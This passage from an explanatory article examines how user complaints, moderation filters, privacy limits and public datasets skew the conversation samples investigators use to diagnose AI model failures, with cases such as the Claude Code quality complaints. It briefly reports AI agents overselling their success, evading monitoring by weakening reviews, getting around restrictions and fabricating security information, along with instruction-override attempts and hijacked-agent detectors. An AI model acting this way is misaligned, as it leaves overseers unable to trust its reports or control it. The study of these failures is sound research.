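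It also misses failures that leave the user content, including many that Sharma and colleagues found. The twofold difference is also modest. If the user's mood worsened in one conversation in ten, and those conversations were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would account for only about 18% of all violations. A prompt set drawn from them would be richer in failures than a random one, but it could still miss any mechanism whose failures never upset people. Sheahan's search also covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

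When a user does react, investigators still have to find where the model went wrong. Sheahan describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro with an ambiguous instruction about what to delete. The macro removed entire rows, and the user complained after running it and losing data. Investigators should cut this conversation before the model writes the macro, because cutting it just after the complaint would test how the model responds to an angry user.

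Sheahan notes that the problem with the macro would have been hard to detect without the complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found other evidence that users know things automated judges don't. They had models revise their answers with and without user feedback, both on artificial examples with known correct answers and on more natural data. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when only the feedback had made the fix possible, language-model judges frequently preferred the version that was still wrong, so for some failures the user's complaint may be the best evidence in the log.

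### The Claude Code complaints

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gotten worse. According to Fortune (2026), some cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The decline was real and had several causes, which Anthropic took weeks to separate.

The most detailed complaint came from a team that had kept its own logs. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted an audit that Claude had written from the team's data on 6,852 sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo. The sessions ran from 30 January to 1 April and contained 234,760 tool calls. Claude read 6.6 files per edit in the early weeks but only 2.0 by mid-March.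 Over the same period, the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and users interrupted it more than six times as often.

The audit linked this decline to a change in how Claude Code handled the model's *thinking*, the reasoning text it generates before acting. In early March, that text disappeared from the team's logs within about a week. But in the team's data, the decline started earlier. The estimated length of the reasoning had fallen by about two-thirds by late February, and Claude was already reading only 2.8 files per edit in the week of 16 February. The team had also changed how it worked, going from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to at least five to ten in March.

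Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning had changed only the display. The model was still reasoning, but the text no longer appeared in the transcripts stored on users' computers, which could have misled anyone analysing them. He pointed to two other changes that did affect reasoning. In February, the new Opus 4.6 model had begun deciding how long to reason, a feature called adaptive thinking. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting from high to medium.

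About five hours later, Cherny described five transcripts that a user had reported. The effort setting was high throughout, so the new default couldn't explain these failures. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a software version number and a list of packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking seemed to be allowing too little reasoning on some turns, and suggested turning it off while the team investigated.

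Five failing transcripts were enough to rule out the effort setting as the only cause and to suggest another. They also made it possible to compare turns with and without reasoning in the same conversation, although the model had chosen when to reason, so the two kinds of turn may have differed in other ways. Turning adaptive thinking off was a better test, but the results were mixed. One user said it made a huge difference but couldn't share session IDs, so Anthropic couldn't look up those conversations. Another turned it off and soon reported more bad sessions.

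On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Where it applied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, unless users chose a higher setting | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour | Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools |
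| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Coding quality fell |

Because the changes affected different sessions at different times, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Pooling complaints from late March and early April would have mixed the effects of the lower effort setting and the deletion bug. Grouping sessions by date, effort setting and idle time would have helped separate these effects, if the logs recorded all three.

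Anthropic's own testing didn't initially reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic discovered its effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

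The three changes don't explain everything in the audit. The decline it measured in February came before any of them, and its data ended before the instruction to write less took effect. Adaptive thinking began at about the right time, but Anthropic doesn't mention it in its account. The five transcripts therefore suggest a possible further cause, which that account neither confirms nor rules out.

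Anthropic found these causes by debugging the software and testing the product, without analysing the model's activations. Such an analysis could easily have gone wrong. If investigators had replayed a session affected by the deletion bug with all its earlier reasoning restored, the failure might have disappeared. If they had instead replayed exactly what the model received, they might have found a mechanism in the model for continuing a task without its earlier reasoning, even though the fault was in the software that deleted that reasoning.

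The user reports had gaps, but they revealed problems that Anthropic's own checks had missed. The company says it was ultimately able to find and fix these problems because users sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples. Those users were probably better placed than most to notice a decline. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ said that falling quality is obvious when someone works with Claude directly, but can stay hidden in automated pipelines until three tasks later.

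## How do moderation filters and automated judges shape the sample?

A developer can run an automated filter over every conversation, including output that no person reads, so flags can reveal failures that users never report. Flagged conversations are also easy to collect, and some companies keep them longer than other conversations. But a prompt set built from flags depends on which problems the filter's developers anticipated, and in some products the filter has also changed the conversation.

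### What filters don't look for

Suppose the travel developer fixes the copying failures and sets up a judge to catch any that remain. The judge flags a conversation if the assistant has already confirmed one cancellation and then says another booking is cancelled without calling the tool. This judge would catch most copying failures but almost no missing-tool failures, and every correct flag would seem to confirm the original diagnosis.

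Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 1.5 million English user turns from a 2023 collection of chatbot conversations for users who insulted, threatened or tried to coerce the model. They used a list of text patterns and OpenAI's moderation tool, and both had large blind spots. The moderation tool missed attempts to override the model's instructions, because such attempts needn't contain anything toxic. The pattern list missed toxic requests that were politely worded.

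Language-model judges can be unreliable when asked to look for anything suspicious. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested them on several kinds of hidden manipulation, with and without telling them which kind to look for. Without that information, most judges missed many real cases and raised too many false alarms to be useful when manipulation was rare.

A lack of flags is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes automated monitoring of most of the company's internal traffic. In less than 0.01% of completions, the monitoring found the model getting around restrictions or fabricating security-relevant information. It found no long-term strategic deception, but it might not have flagged successful deception.

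### Blocked and rerouted responses

Some filters also intervene in the conversation, so the logged reply may not come from the model under investigation. Anthropic's recent models run with separate classifiers that can stop a request about, for example, cybersecurity or biology. In Claude's apps, a less capable Claude model then answers by default, and the user sees a notice. Customers who use the API, which connects their own software to the model, get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what the API returns in each case:

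| What happens | What the response contains |
|---|---|
| The classifier stops the request before any output, with no fallback | An empty reply with a refusal code |
| It stops a reply that the user is already watching appear, with a fallback | The start of one model's reply, then a second model's continuation |
| It stops a reply before the API has delivered any of it, with a fallback | Only the second model's reply, without the first model's partial text |
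| The user continues a conversation that recently switched models | Often a reply from the second model, with no marker of a switch in the content |

In the last case, other fields in the response still identify the model that answered. If a log keeps only the text, investigators may replay a Fable 5 conversation to study a mistake that Opus 4.8 made. The mistake may not reappear, and they may discard the case as a fluke.

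A single flag can affect many later turns. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the apps stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause the switch.

Refusals are easy to misattribute too. Anthropic returns the same refusal code whether a classifier blocked the request or the model declined it, and customers need a separate category field to tell the two apart. A team studying why a model refuses harmless requests could waste time examining the model when the classifier blocked them.

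An intervention that leaves no trace in the log would be even harder to investigate. Willison (2026) quotes the original Fable 5 system card, which described hidden safeguards for requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective on these requests by modifying the prompt, changing the model's activations or fine-tuning it, and expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company switched to a visible fallback the day after release, following criticism from researchers. Under the original plan, a log could have recorded the right model and the user's exact words, but a replay would still have run a different computation.

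Investigators can rerun a blocked conversation with the filter off to see what the model does. They should generate several replies, because models usually generate text with some randomness and any one reply may differ from the one the filter stopped.

### When half the flags are false

Filters also flag harmless text, and when failures are rare, even an accurate filter can produce more false flags than real ones. Suppose a failure has a prevalence $\theta$ of 0.1%. The filter's *recall* $r$, the share of failures it flags, is 90%, and its *false-positive rate* $f$, the share of harmless conversations it flags, is 0.1%. Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are real:

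$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{r\theta}{r\theta+f(1-\theta)} = \frac{0.9\times0.001}{0.9\times0.001+0.001\times0.999}\approx 47\%.$$

In a million conversations, the filter flags 900 of the 1,000 failures and 999 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. When failures are rarer, a smaller share of the flags is real. The travel developer's sampling frame has 1,000 failures in six million conversations, so the same filter would produce 900 real flags and about 6,000 false ones. Only 13% of the flags would be real.

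In the million conversations, perfect recall would raise the share of flags that are real failures only from 47% to 50%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 64%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives a similar result: when violations are rare, false positives cause most of the relative error in estimates of how common they are.

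*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect for a detector that scored a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one about 88% of the time. With the threshold set at a level meant to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of the sessions it flagged had been attacked when 2% of all sessions were attacked. That share fell to 0.4% when 0.1% of all sessions were attacked.

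The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless text. This detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of a harder harmless set. A rate measured on general chat may therefore be much too low for a product whose users often discuss security.

### Studying the filter by mistake

Investigators who look for what flagged conversations have in common may find the filter's trigger instead of the cause of the failure. Suppose the filter in the example of a million conversations flags every conversation that contains a certain phrase, and no others. A feature that responds to the phrase is active in all 1,899 flagged conversations, while a feature that causes the failure is active in only the 900 that are real failures, or 47%. If investigators rank features by how much more often they are active in flagged conversations than in unflagged ones, the phrase feature is likely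 to rank first.

Reading the conversations and removing the false flags only partly fixes this. The remaining 900 failures all contain the phrase, because the filter missed the 100 failures without it. If these 900 are compared with ordinary traffic, the phrase still looks like part of the failure. The 999 false flags make better comparison prompts, since they contain the phrase but not the failure.

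*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) shows how far a single trigger can dominate a flagged set. It examines a production system that generates questions about a customer database, along with the SQL queries that retrieve the answers. A judge based on GPT-4o mini checks whether each query fits its question. Two of the researchers reviewed 234 question-query pairs, most of which the judge had flagged. The judge had flagged 36 of the 42 faulty queries, but also 148 of the 192 correct ones.

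They attributed 98 of those 148 false flags to one mistake. When query results included codes such as "E" or "z", the judge treated only the grades A to D as valid and flagged the query for including others, although the question didn't require removing them. (A second reader put only about two-thirds of these cases in the same category.) So more than half of all the flags in the set came from the judge's error. Anyone who analysed the flagged queries to learn why the query-writing models fail would probably have found features for unusual letter codes.

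Hiding the query results from the judge reduced the share of correct queries it wrongly flagged from 77% to 7%, but raised the share of faulty queries it missed from 14% to 60%. A prompt set built from the judge's flags would therefore include fewer harmless cases but leave out most of the failures.

Filters that match wording also tend to collect copies. In the traffic that Zeng and colleagues studied, the patterns for detecting attempts to override a model's instructions produced 6,403 flags but only 2,199 distinct texts, because users pasted in the same templates. Repeated templates would get extra weight in any average across prompts.

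A filter that reads the model's activations creates a further problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that flags about 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If investigators built a prompt set from these flags, the activation pattern that the probe detects would be strong in nearly every prompt, because only prompts with high probe scores would be included. Investigators would still have to use patching to test whether that pattern causes the behaviour.

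### How much filters disagree

Two reasonable filters can select quite different conversations from the same log. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) ran OpenAI's moderation tool and an open-source classifier called Detoxify on about a million ChatGPT conversations. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns as toxic and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%. Both flagged only 3.73%, which is about 36% of the turns that at least one tool flagged. When the researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so each tool was missing many real cases.

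Newer tools also disagree. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) used Cohen's kappa to compare three models that screen text for unsafe content. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge, and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

Moderation models disagree largely because they define unsafe content differently. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% of the material and Google's ShieldGemma 1%, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which covers medical, legal and financial guidance and often included therapists' routine suggestions.

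More detailed definitions reduce disagreement between automated judges. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had six models judge WildChat conversations for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, but in only 1.5 of every 1,000 when given a document of more than 300 lines.

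That is a large improvement, but 1.5 disagreements per 1,000 conversations is still more than the rate of a failure that occurs once in 1,000. Judges that follow the same document will probably also share its omissions. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, had trouble even with the long version. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, it over-flagged, often because it reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions, such as by treating fictional characters as real victims.

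### When one kind of failure looks like two

Since every source misses something, investigators may combine user reports with automated flags. This widens the sample, but it can create a pattern that doesn't exist among the failures as a whole. Suppose there are 10,000 failures, all from one mechanism. In 10% of them, the mistake costs the user money, and the user always reports it. In an independently chosen 10%, the reply contains a phrase that the filter always flags. Nobody reports or flags the rest.

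| | Reply contains the phrase | Reply doesn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake costs money | 100 | 900 |
| Mistake doesn't cost money | 900 | 8,100 |

The 8,100 failures with neither trait never enter the set. Among the 1,900 that do, the phrase appears in 10% of the failures that cost money and in all of those that didn't. The correlation between the two traits is −0.9 in the set, although it is zero across all 10,000 failures. Investigators would see two almost separate groups, failures that cost money and failures that contain the phrase, and might look for a different mechanism behind each. Statisticians call this *Berkson's bias*, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using the example of hospital patients.

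The same reversal appears in the counts that Zeng and colleagues report from real traffic. Of 1.5 million turns, their pattern list flagged 31,755 and the moderation tool's harassment and hate categories flagged 16,484, with 3,240 in both groups. If the flags were independent, only about 350 turns would have both. The real overlap is about nine times as large, so a turn with one flag is much more likely than average to have the other. But someone who saw only the roughly 45,000 turns with at least one flag might conclude that the two flags rarely occur together.

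The two detectors pick up partly different behaviour, and a labelling check by Zeng and colleagues is better evidence of this than the small overlap. They had a language model label 223 turns that the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate but the pattern list had not. The model judged that 8% contained hostility aimed at the assistant and that the rest were requests for toxic content. One of the researchers relabelled 22 of these turns without seeing the model's answers, and all 22 labels matched.

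### Checking what the filter didn't flag

To find out what a filter misses, investigators have to read some of the conversations it didn't flag. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found four that belonged in the study. With so few turns checked, the share of unflagged turns that belonged in the study could plausibly be from 5.5% to 30.6%.

Rare failures need much larger checks. In the Bayes example, the filter missed 100 failures among about 998,000 unflagged conversations, or roughly one in 10,000. A random check of 10,000 unflagged conversations would have a 37% chance of finding none of them. If investigators checked only 3,000 and found nothing, the upper bound from the rule of three would be about 1,000 missed failures, more than the 900 the filter caught.

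The WildChat results suggest that adding a different kind of filter can speed up the search, and investigators can also give suspicious-looking conversations a higher chance of selection. They should still choose some conversations to check at random, because the second filter will miss some too. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, similarly suggest starting with a random sample and using existing automated checks alongside it.

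Investigators have to weight flagged and unflagged conversations to combine them in one estimate. Berlin and Swanda drew 200 suspected violations and 1,000 likely negatives for each category, then weighted the results to match the original traffic.

Checking more unflagged cases isn't always the best use of review time. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines how errors in AI-generated labels distort statistical results. In an audit of 350 LinkedIn records, it estimates that missed cases caused 91% of the distortion, and it recommends checking more unflagged records. After a change to the labelling rule, the estimate fell to about half, and the recommendation changed to checking both flagged and unflagged records. Small audits can also mislead reviewers about which group to check. In a simulation where missed cases caused only 12% of the distortion, an audit of 400 records produced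 an estimate of 45%.

Even one missed failure is worth tracing for investigators looking for mechanisms, because patching may show that it has a different cause from the flagged failures.

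## What do privacy limits remove, and what can stand in for the missing logs?

Investigators who check unflagged conversations at random can draw only from those they are allowed to open. Users' privacy settings, contracts with business customers and deletion schedules remove many conversations from the sampling frame, usually before anyone knows there is a failure to diagnose. Some of these losses only make the sample smaller, but others remove every example of a particular failure mechanism.

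### What leaves the frame

For their deployment forecasts, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They then excluded the kinds of traffic listed in the table, and they caution that their failure rates are most representative of the traffic that remained. The table's right-hand column is an inference from how people use each product.

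| Excluded traffic | Failures that probably go with it |
|---|---|
| Users who opted out | Failures in confidential work or personal matters, if people who discuss these opt out more often |
| Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history | Failures on subjects that people don't want a record of |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Failures involving a company's internal documents and software |
| API traffic | Failures that depend on another company's system prompt or tools |
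| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Failures that build up over long sessions of editing files and running commands |
| Conversations with attachments | Misread files, and instructions hidden inside documents |
| OpenAI employees | Failures in features that only staff can use so far |

An exclusion does little harm to a diagnosis if the excluded conversations fail for the same reasons as the rest. In the travel example, the frame lost a quarter of the copying failures, but the remaining 900 are plenty for a diagnosis. If the partners' contracts had barred all access, the frame would have held no missing-tool failures, and weighting could not have recovered them.

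Developers often exclude business products entirely because they don't control the data. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, for example, doesn't apply when the company processes data for commercial customers, because the customer is the data controller, the party that decides how to use the data. Failures that come from a customer's own system prompt, such as the missing-tool failure, may therefore be the hardest for a developer to collect.

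Deletion removes conversations by age. Suppose the travel developer deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days but keeps flagged ones for two years. A fault begins on 1 March, and investigators start work on 15 April. By then, all unflagged conversations from before 16 March are gone, including the successful ones from February that would have made natural comparison prompts. Only flagged conversations remain from the fault's first two weeks, so even a random sample from that period contains nothing else. Anthropic's retention rules can have a similar effect because the company keeps user-rated conversations longer than ordinary ones.

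Redaction keeps a conversation available for sampling but changes its text. Williams and colleagues automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifying information before using any conversation. Investigators can still count failures in redacted text, but when they replay it, a placeholder may change how the model reaches its answer. Replacing names with letters stopped circuits from transferring in Rai and colleagues' tests. An investigator using redacted logs could therefore find a real mechanism for handling placeholders and miss the one that caused the failure. Realistic substitute names with the same number of tokens as the originals would be safer, provided the failure still occurs.

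Removing account identifiers also prevents investigators from telling whether 60 failures come from 60 people or from one. Replacing each identifier with a random code would preserve that information.

### Why the limits exist

People tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and affairs, and exposure can do lasting harm. In July 2026, *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* (Cox, 2026) reported that users' Claude chats were appearing in Google search results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the harms the company tries to prevent when it shares usage data, such as someone showing that a named person had discussed their bankruptcy with Claude, or learning something sensitive about the members of one local congregation.

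Removing names doesn't prevent this, because an outsider can match the remaining details with public records and social media. Anthropic assumes that an attacker will use the most capable AI models to do so. It also treats exposing a company's unannounced plans as a harm, which is one reason to be careful with business traffic.

Random sampling exposes far more people than reading complaints does. When the travel developer split 300,000 checks evenly between chat-app and partner conversations, it could expect about 74 failures, so more than 299,900 of the conversations would have nothing to do with the problem. An automated judge reduces the intrusion because staff need to read only what it flags, but it still processes everyone's text, and users may reasonably object to that too.

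Privacy and diagnosis conflict most when conversations are personal. Sharma and colleagues found that the risk of Claude distorting users' beliefs or choices was far more common in conversations about relationships than in those about software. The conversations most useful to investigators therefore include many of the most private ones. If developers read these too freely, more users would probably opt out, which would shrink the sampling frame further.

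### The September 2025 postmortem

Anthropic has said that its privacy controls hampered its investigation of three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. A server misconfiguration corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in late August, and a compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms varied between hardware platforms, so users' reports didn't point to any single cause.

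Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In a postmortem passage quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), the company adds that its controls limit how and when engineers can access users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't sent in as feedback. These controls protected users but kept engineers from examining conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. An archived Anthropic policy lists debugging among the permitted uses of personal data, so the obstacle wasn't a general ban on using such data for repairs.

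Under such controls, a conversation is much more likely to be included if the user complained, so the prompt set tends to miss failures that users don't report, including intermittent faults that go away when the user asks again. Engineers may never see those conversations, even though each contains a failing turn and a successful turn to compare it with.

The privacy limits didn't prevent a diagnosis. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on the incident's public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations. These faults were in the software and hardware configuration that served the models, where engineers could look for them without reading conversations. A failure in a model's own computation leaves no faulty line of code to find, so losing the prompts would probably matter more.

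### Why a summary can't replace a prompt

Developers can learn a good deal about their traffic without letting people read it. Anthropic does this with Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions about each one, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. The tool groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each. The tool drops or merges any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers receive the descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

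If the travel developer ran such a tool on 250,000 of its 10 million monthly conversations, the sample would contain, on average, 30 copying failures and 20 missing-tool failures. Investigators who saw a cluster described as "assistant confirmed a cancellation that didn't happen" would learn that the failure exists and roughly how to search for it. If they also asked which app each conversation came from, they would know to sample partner conversations separately.

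They couldn't find the cause by running the description through the model, because a one-sentence summary leaves out the partner's system prompt and the earlier confirmation text that the attention heads copy. The model would be processing a sentence about a false cancellation instead of handling a request to cancel.

The tool also groups conversations by topic, and the two causes of false cancellations look alike in a summary, so both kinds of failure would probably land in the same cluster. If the tool separated them but required at least 25 accounts per cluster, the 20 missing-tool failures would disappear from the results or end up in a broader cluster. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, which will improve privacy but make rare failures harder to see.

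Anthropic warns against treating the clusters as measurements. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. Descriptions can also be exaggerated, for example by calling ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". In an earlier validation, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description, but that test covered only conversation topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour.

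### Keeping the analysis inside

Developers could also run the analysis of the model's internals inside the privacy boundary. Software would replay the failing conversations on the developer's servers, compute attribution scores, and release only averages for groups with enough users. This would combine Anthropic's approach to usage data with ordinary circuit discovery and preserve the exact tokens without anyone reading them.

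Here too, averages would hide causes that affect only a minority of the prompts. Clustering the prompts first would help less than usual, because a minimum group size would suppress the smallest clusters, where a rare cause is most likely to show up. Investigators would also need software to write the comparison prompts. Without reading any conversations, they would find it hard to think of new causes to test.

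Investigators can read some of the missing logs if users consent. A user who reports a problem can agree to share the whole conversation, which investigators can replay exactly. To avoid relying on complaints, a developer could have an automated judge find failures in a random sample, then ask the affected users for permission. If 5% of users in the travel developer's frame agreed, the 1,000 failures would yield about 45 copying cases and five missing-tool cases. But the developer may have no way to contact a hotel's guests, and people with the most sensitive conversations will probably refuse most often.

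A model could also rewrite each failing conversation with invented people, places and bookings. Investigators could read and even publish the rewrites, but a small change can remove the cause of the failure. If the rewriting model shortens the partner's system prompt and drops the instruction to confirm every request, the missing-tool failure may disappear. A rewrite that still fails might do so for a different reason. To check, the developer should compare the attribution scores for the original and the rewrite inside the privacy boundary, and would need to release only the result.

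Staff conversations are easier to use because employees can provide the surrounding files and explain what they were doing. For their experiments with agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 internal Codex sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. With that and other information about the original environment, a language model could simulate tool results so well that another model mistook them for real ones about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Without the extra information, the rate was only 11.6%.

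However, staff use may contain few of the failures that other people encounter. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applied the same automated judges to SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding-agent sessions, and to internal coding sessions at Transluce, an AI research organisation. The judges looked for agents that oversold their success or evaded monitoring by weakening reviews without permission. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions (about 95 sessions) and 0.0% of Transluce's (at most one session).

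The comparison doesn't show why Transluce had so few cases. Its staff may have used different models, given them easier tasks or supervised them more closely. Whatever the reason, investigators with only the Transluce sessions would have had almost no cases to trace.

### How well public conversations predict failures

WildChat, the dataset on which Zhao and colleagues compared moderation tools, is the most thoroughly tested public substitute for chat logs. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised transcripts. Investigators can read and replay these conversations and publish the prompt sets they build from them.

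In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether such old conversations can predict how often current models fail. They chose about 100,000 at random, had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. They compared the failure rates with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more production conversations per model.

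For misalignment failures, such as inventing facts or lying about tools, the predictions were off by an average factor of 3.6. If the prediction from WildChat was ten failures per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would put the real rate at 36 or about three. Across all 19 categories, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The predictions were imprecise, but still useful for telling common failures from rare ones because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude.

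In Williams and colleagues' comparison across three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent, private production conversations.

Predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including false claims of finished work and promises to continue in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6, because errors that large in six of the eight misalignment categories would have made the average far higher. Sheahan and Carroll don't explain the discrepancy, but the two numbers probably come from different calculations. A separate statistical measure also showed significantly worse predictions for the agent categories, so it is more certain that the gap exists than how large it is.

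WildChat's conversations are poorly suited to studying agents. About 67% of those sampled had at most two user turns, and in 3% the user only greeted the model. But the conversations still elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, and they were more than a year older than the model. Old public prompts can therefore reveal at least some new failures.

Two sets of conversations can produce the same failure rate through different mechanisms. Suppose the assistant gives false confirmations once in 5,000 conversations, both in a public collection of travel conversations and in real traffic. If the public collection contains no partner system prompts, all of its failures could come from copying. Investigators would then have no examples of the cause behind two-fifths of real failures, even though the rates match. Sheahan and Carroll compared how often models failed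 and didn't examine the models' internal computations, so their results can't show whether WildChat triggers the same mechanisms as private traffic.

Without publishing any private text, a developer could test whether a circuit found on public prompts is also faithful on production failures. Its investigators would run the check on failing production conversations inside the privacy boundary and release only the score. They would still need enough private failures to include the rare causes.

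### What outsiders can see

Even with suitable prompts, researchers outside the company can't inspect the activations of a model whose weights are private, so they can study its behaviour but not trace its mechanisms. They usually can't see its full reasoning text either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that text from the judge, the average error for misalignment failures rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

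In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Each group received Anthropic Insights results from about 250,000 conversations. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. The Claude Code sessions came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

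Specialists at Imperial College London tested the privacy protections by spending two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. But the protections also made mistakes harder to find. Anthropic had the groups test their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, and nobody could open the Claude conversations to check.

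Anthropic also removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's clusters, mainly those describing how users had got around its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it removes the information an outside investigator would most need to reproduce a failure of those safeguards.

In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the plaintiffs sought a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs, while OpenAI wanted to provide only conversations selected by a search. The search would have exposed far fewer people's conversations. But the selected conversations can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces an article, because those without a match are missing, and they may leave out paraphrases that don't match the search terms. An incident prompt set selected by keywords has the same weaknesses.

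Even the full sample can contain only conversations that still exist. In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

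Selective publication can affect outsiders' conclusions even when they need only a few examples. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

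Companies sometimes withhold evidence for reasons other than privacy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, citing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. Investigators could do the same for an incident prompt set by listing the excluded traffic and stating how many failing conversations they couldn't show.

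Preparing evidence for outsiders can also reveal gaps in a company's own search. Anthropic discovered the transcripts missing from its first search for hacking incidents while assembling material to share with METR.

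## How should failures and comparison prompts be drawn?

Investigators have to decide how many conversations to draw from each part of the sampling frame and what to compare the failures with, even when privacy rules leave plenty to choose from. OpenAI faced both decisions when its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation in more detail than most public accounts do, although it attributes the habit to a training reward and doesn't trace a circuit.

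### The goblin investigation

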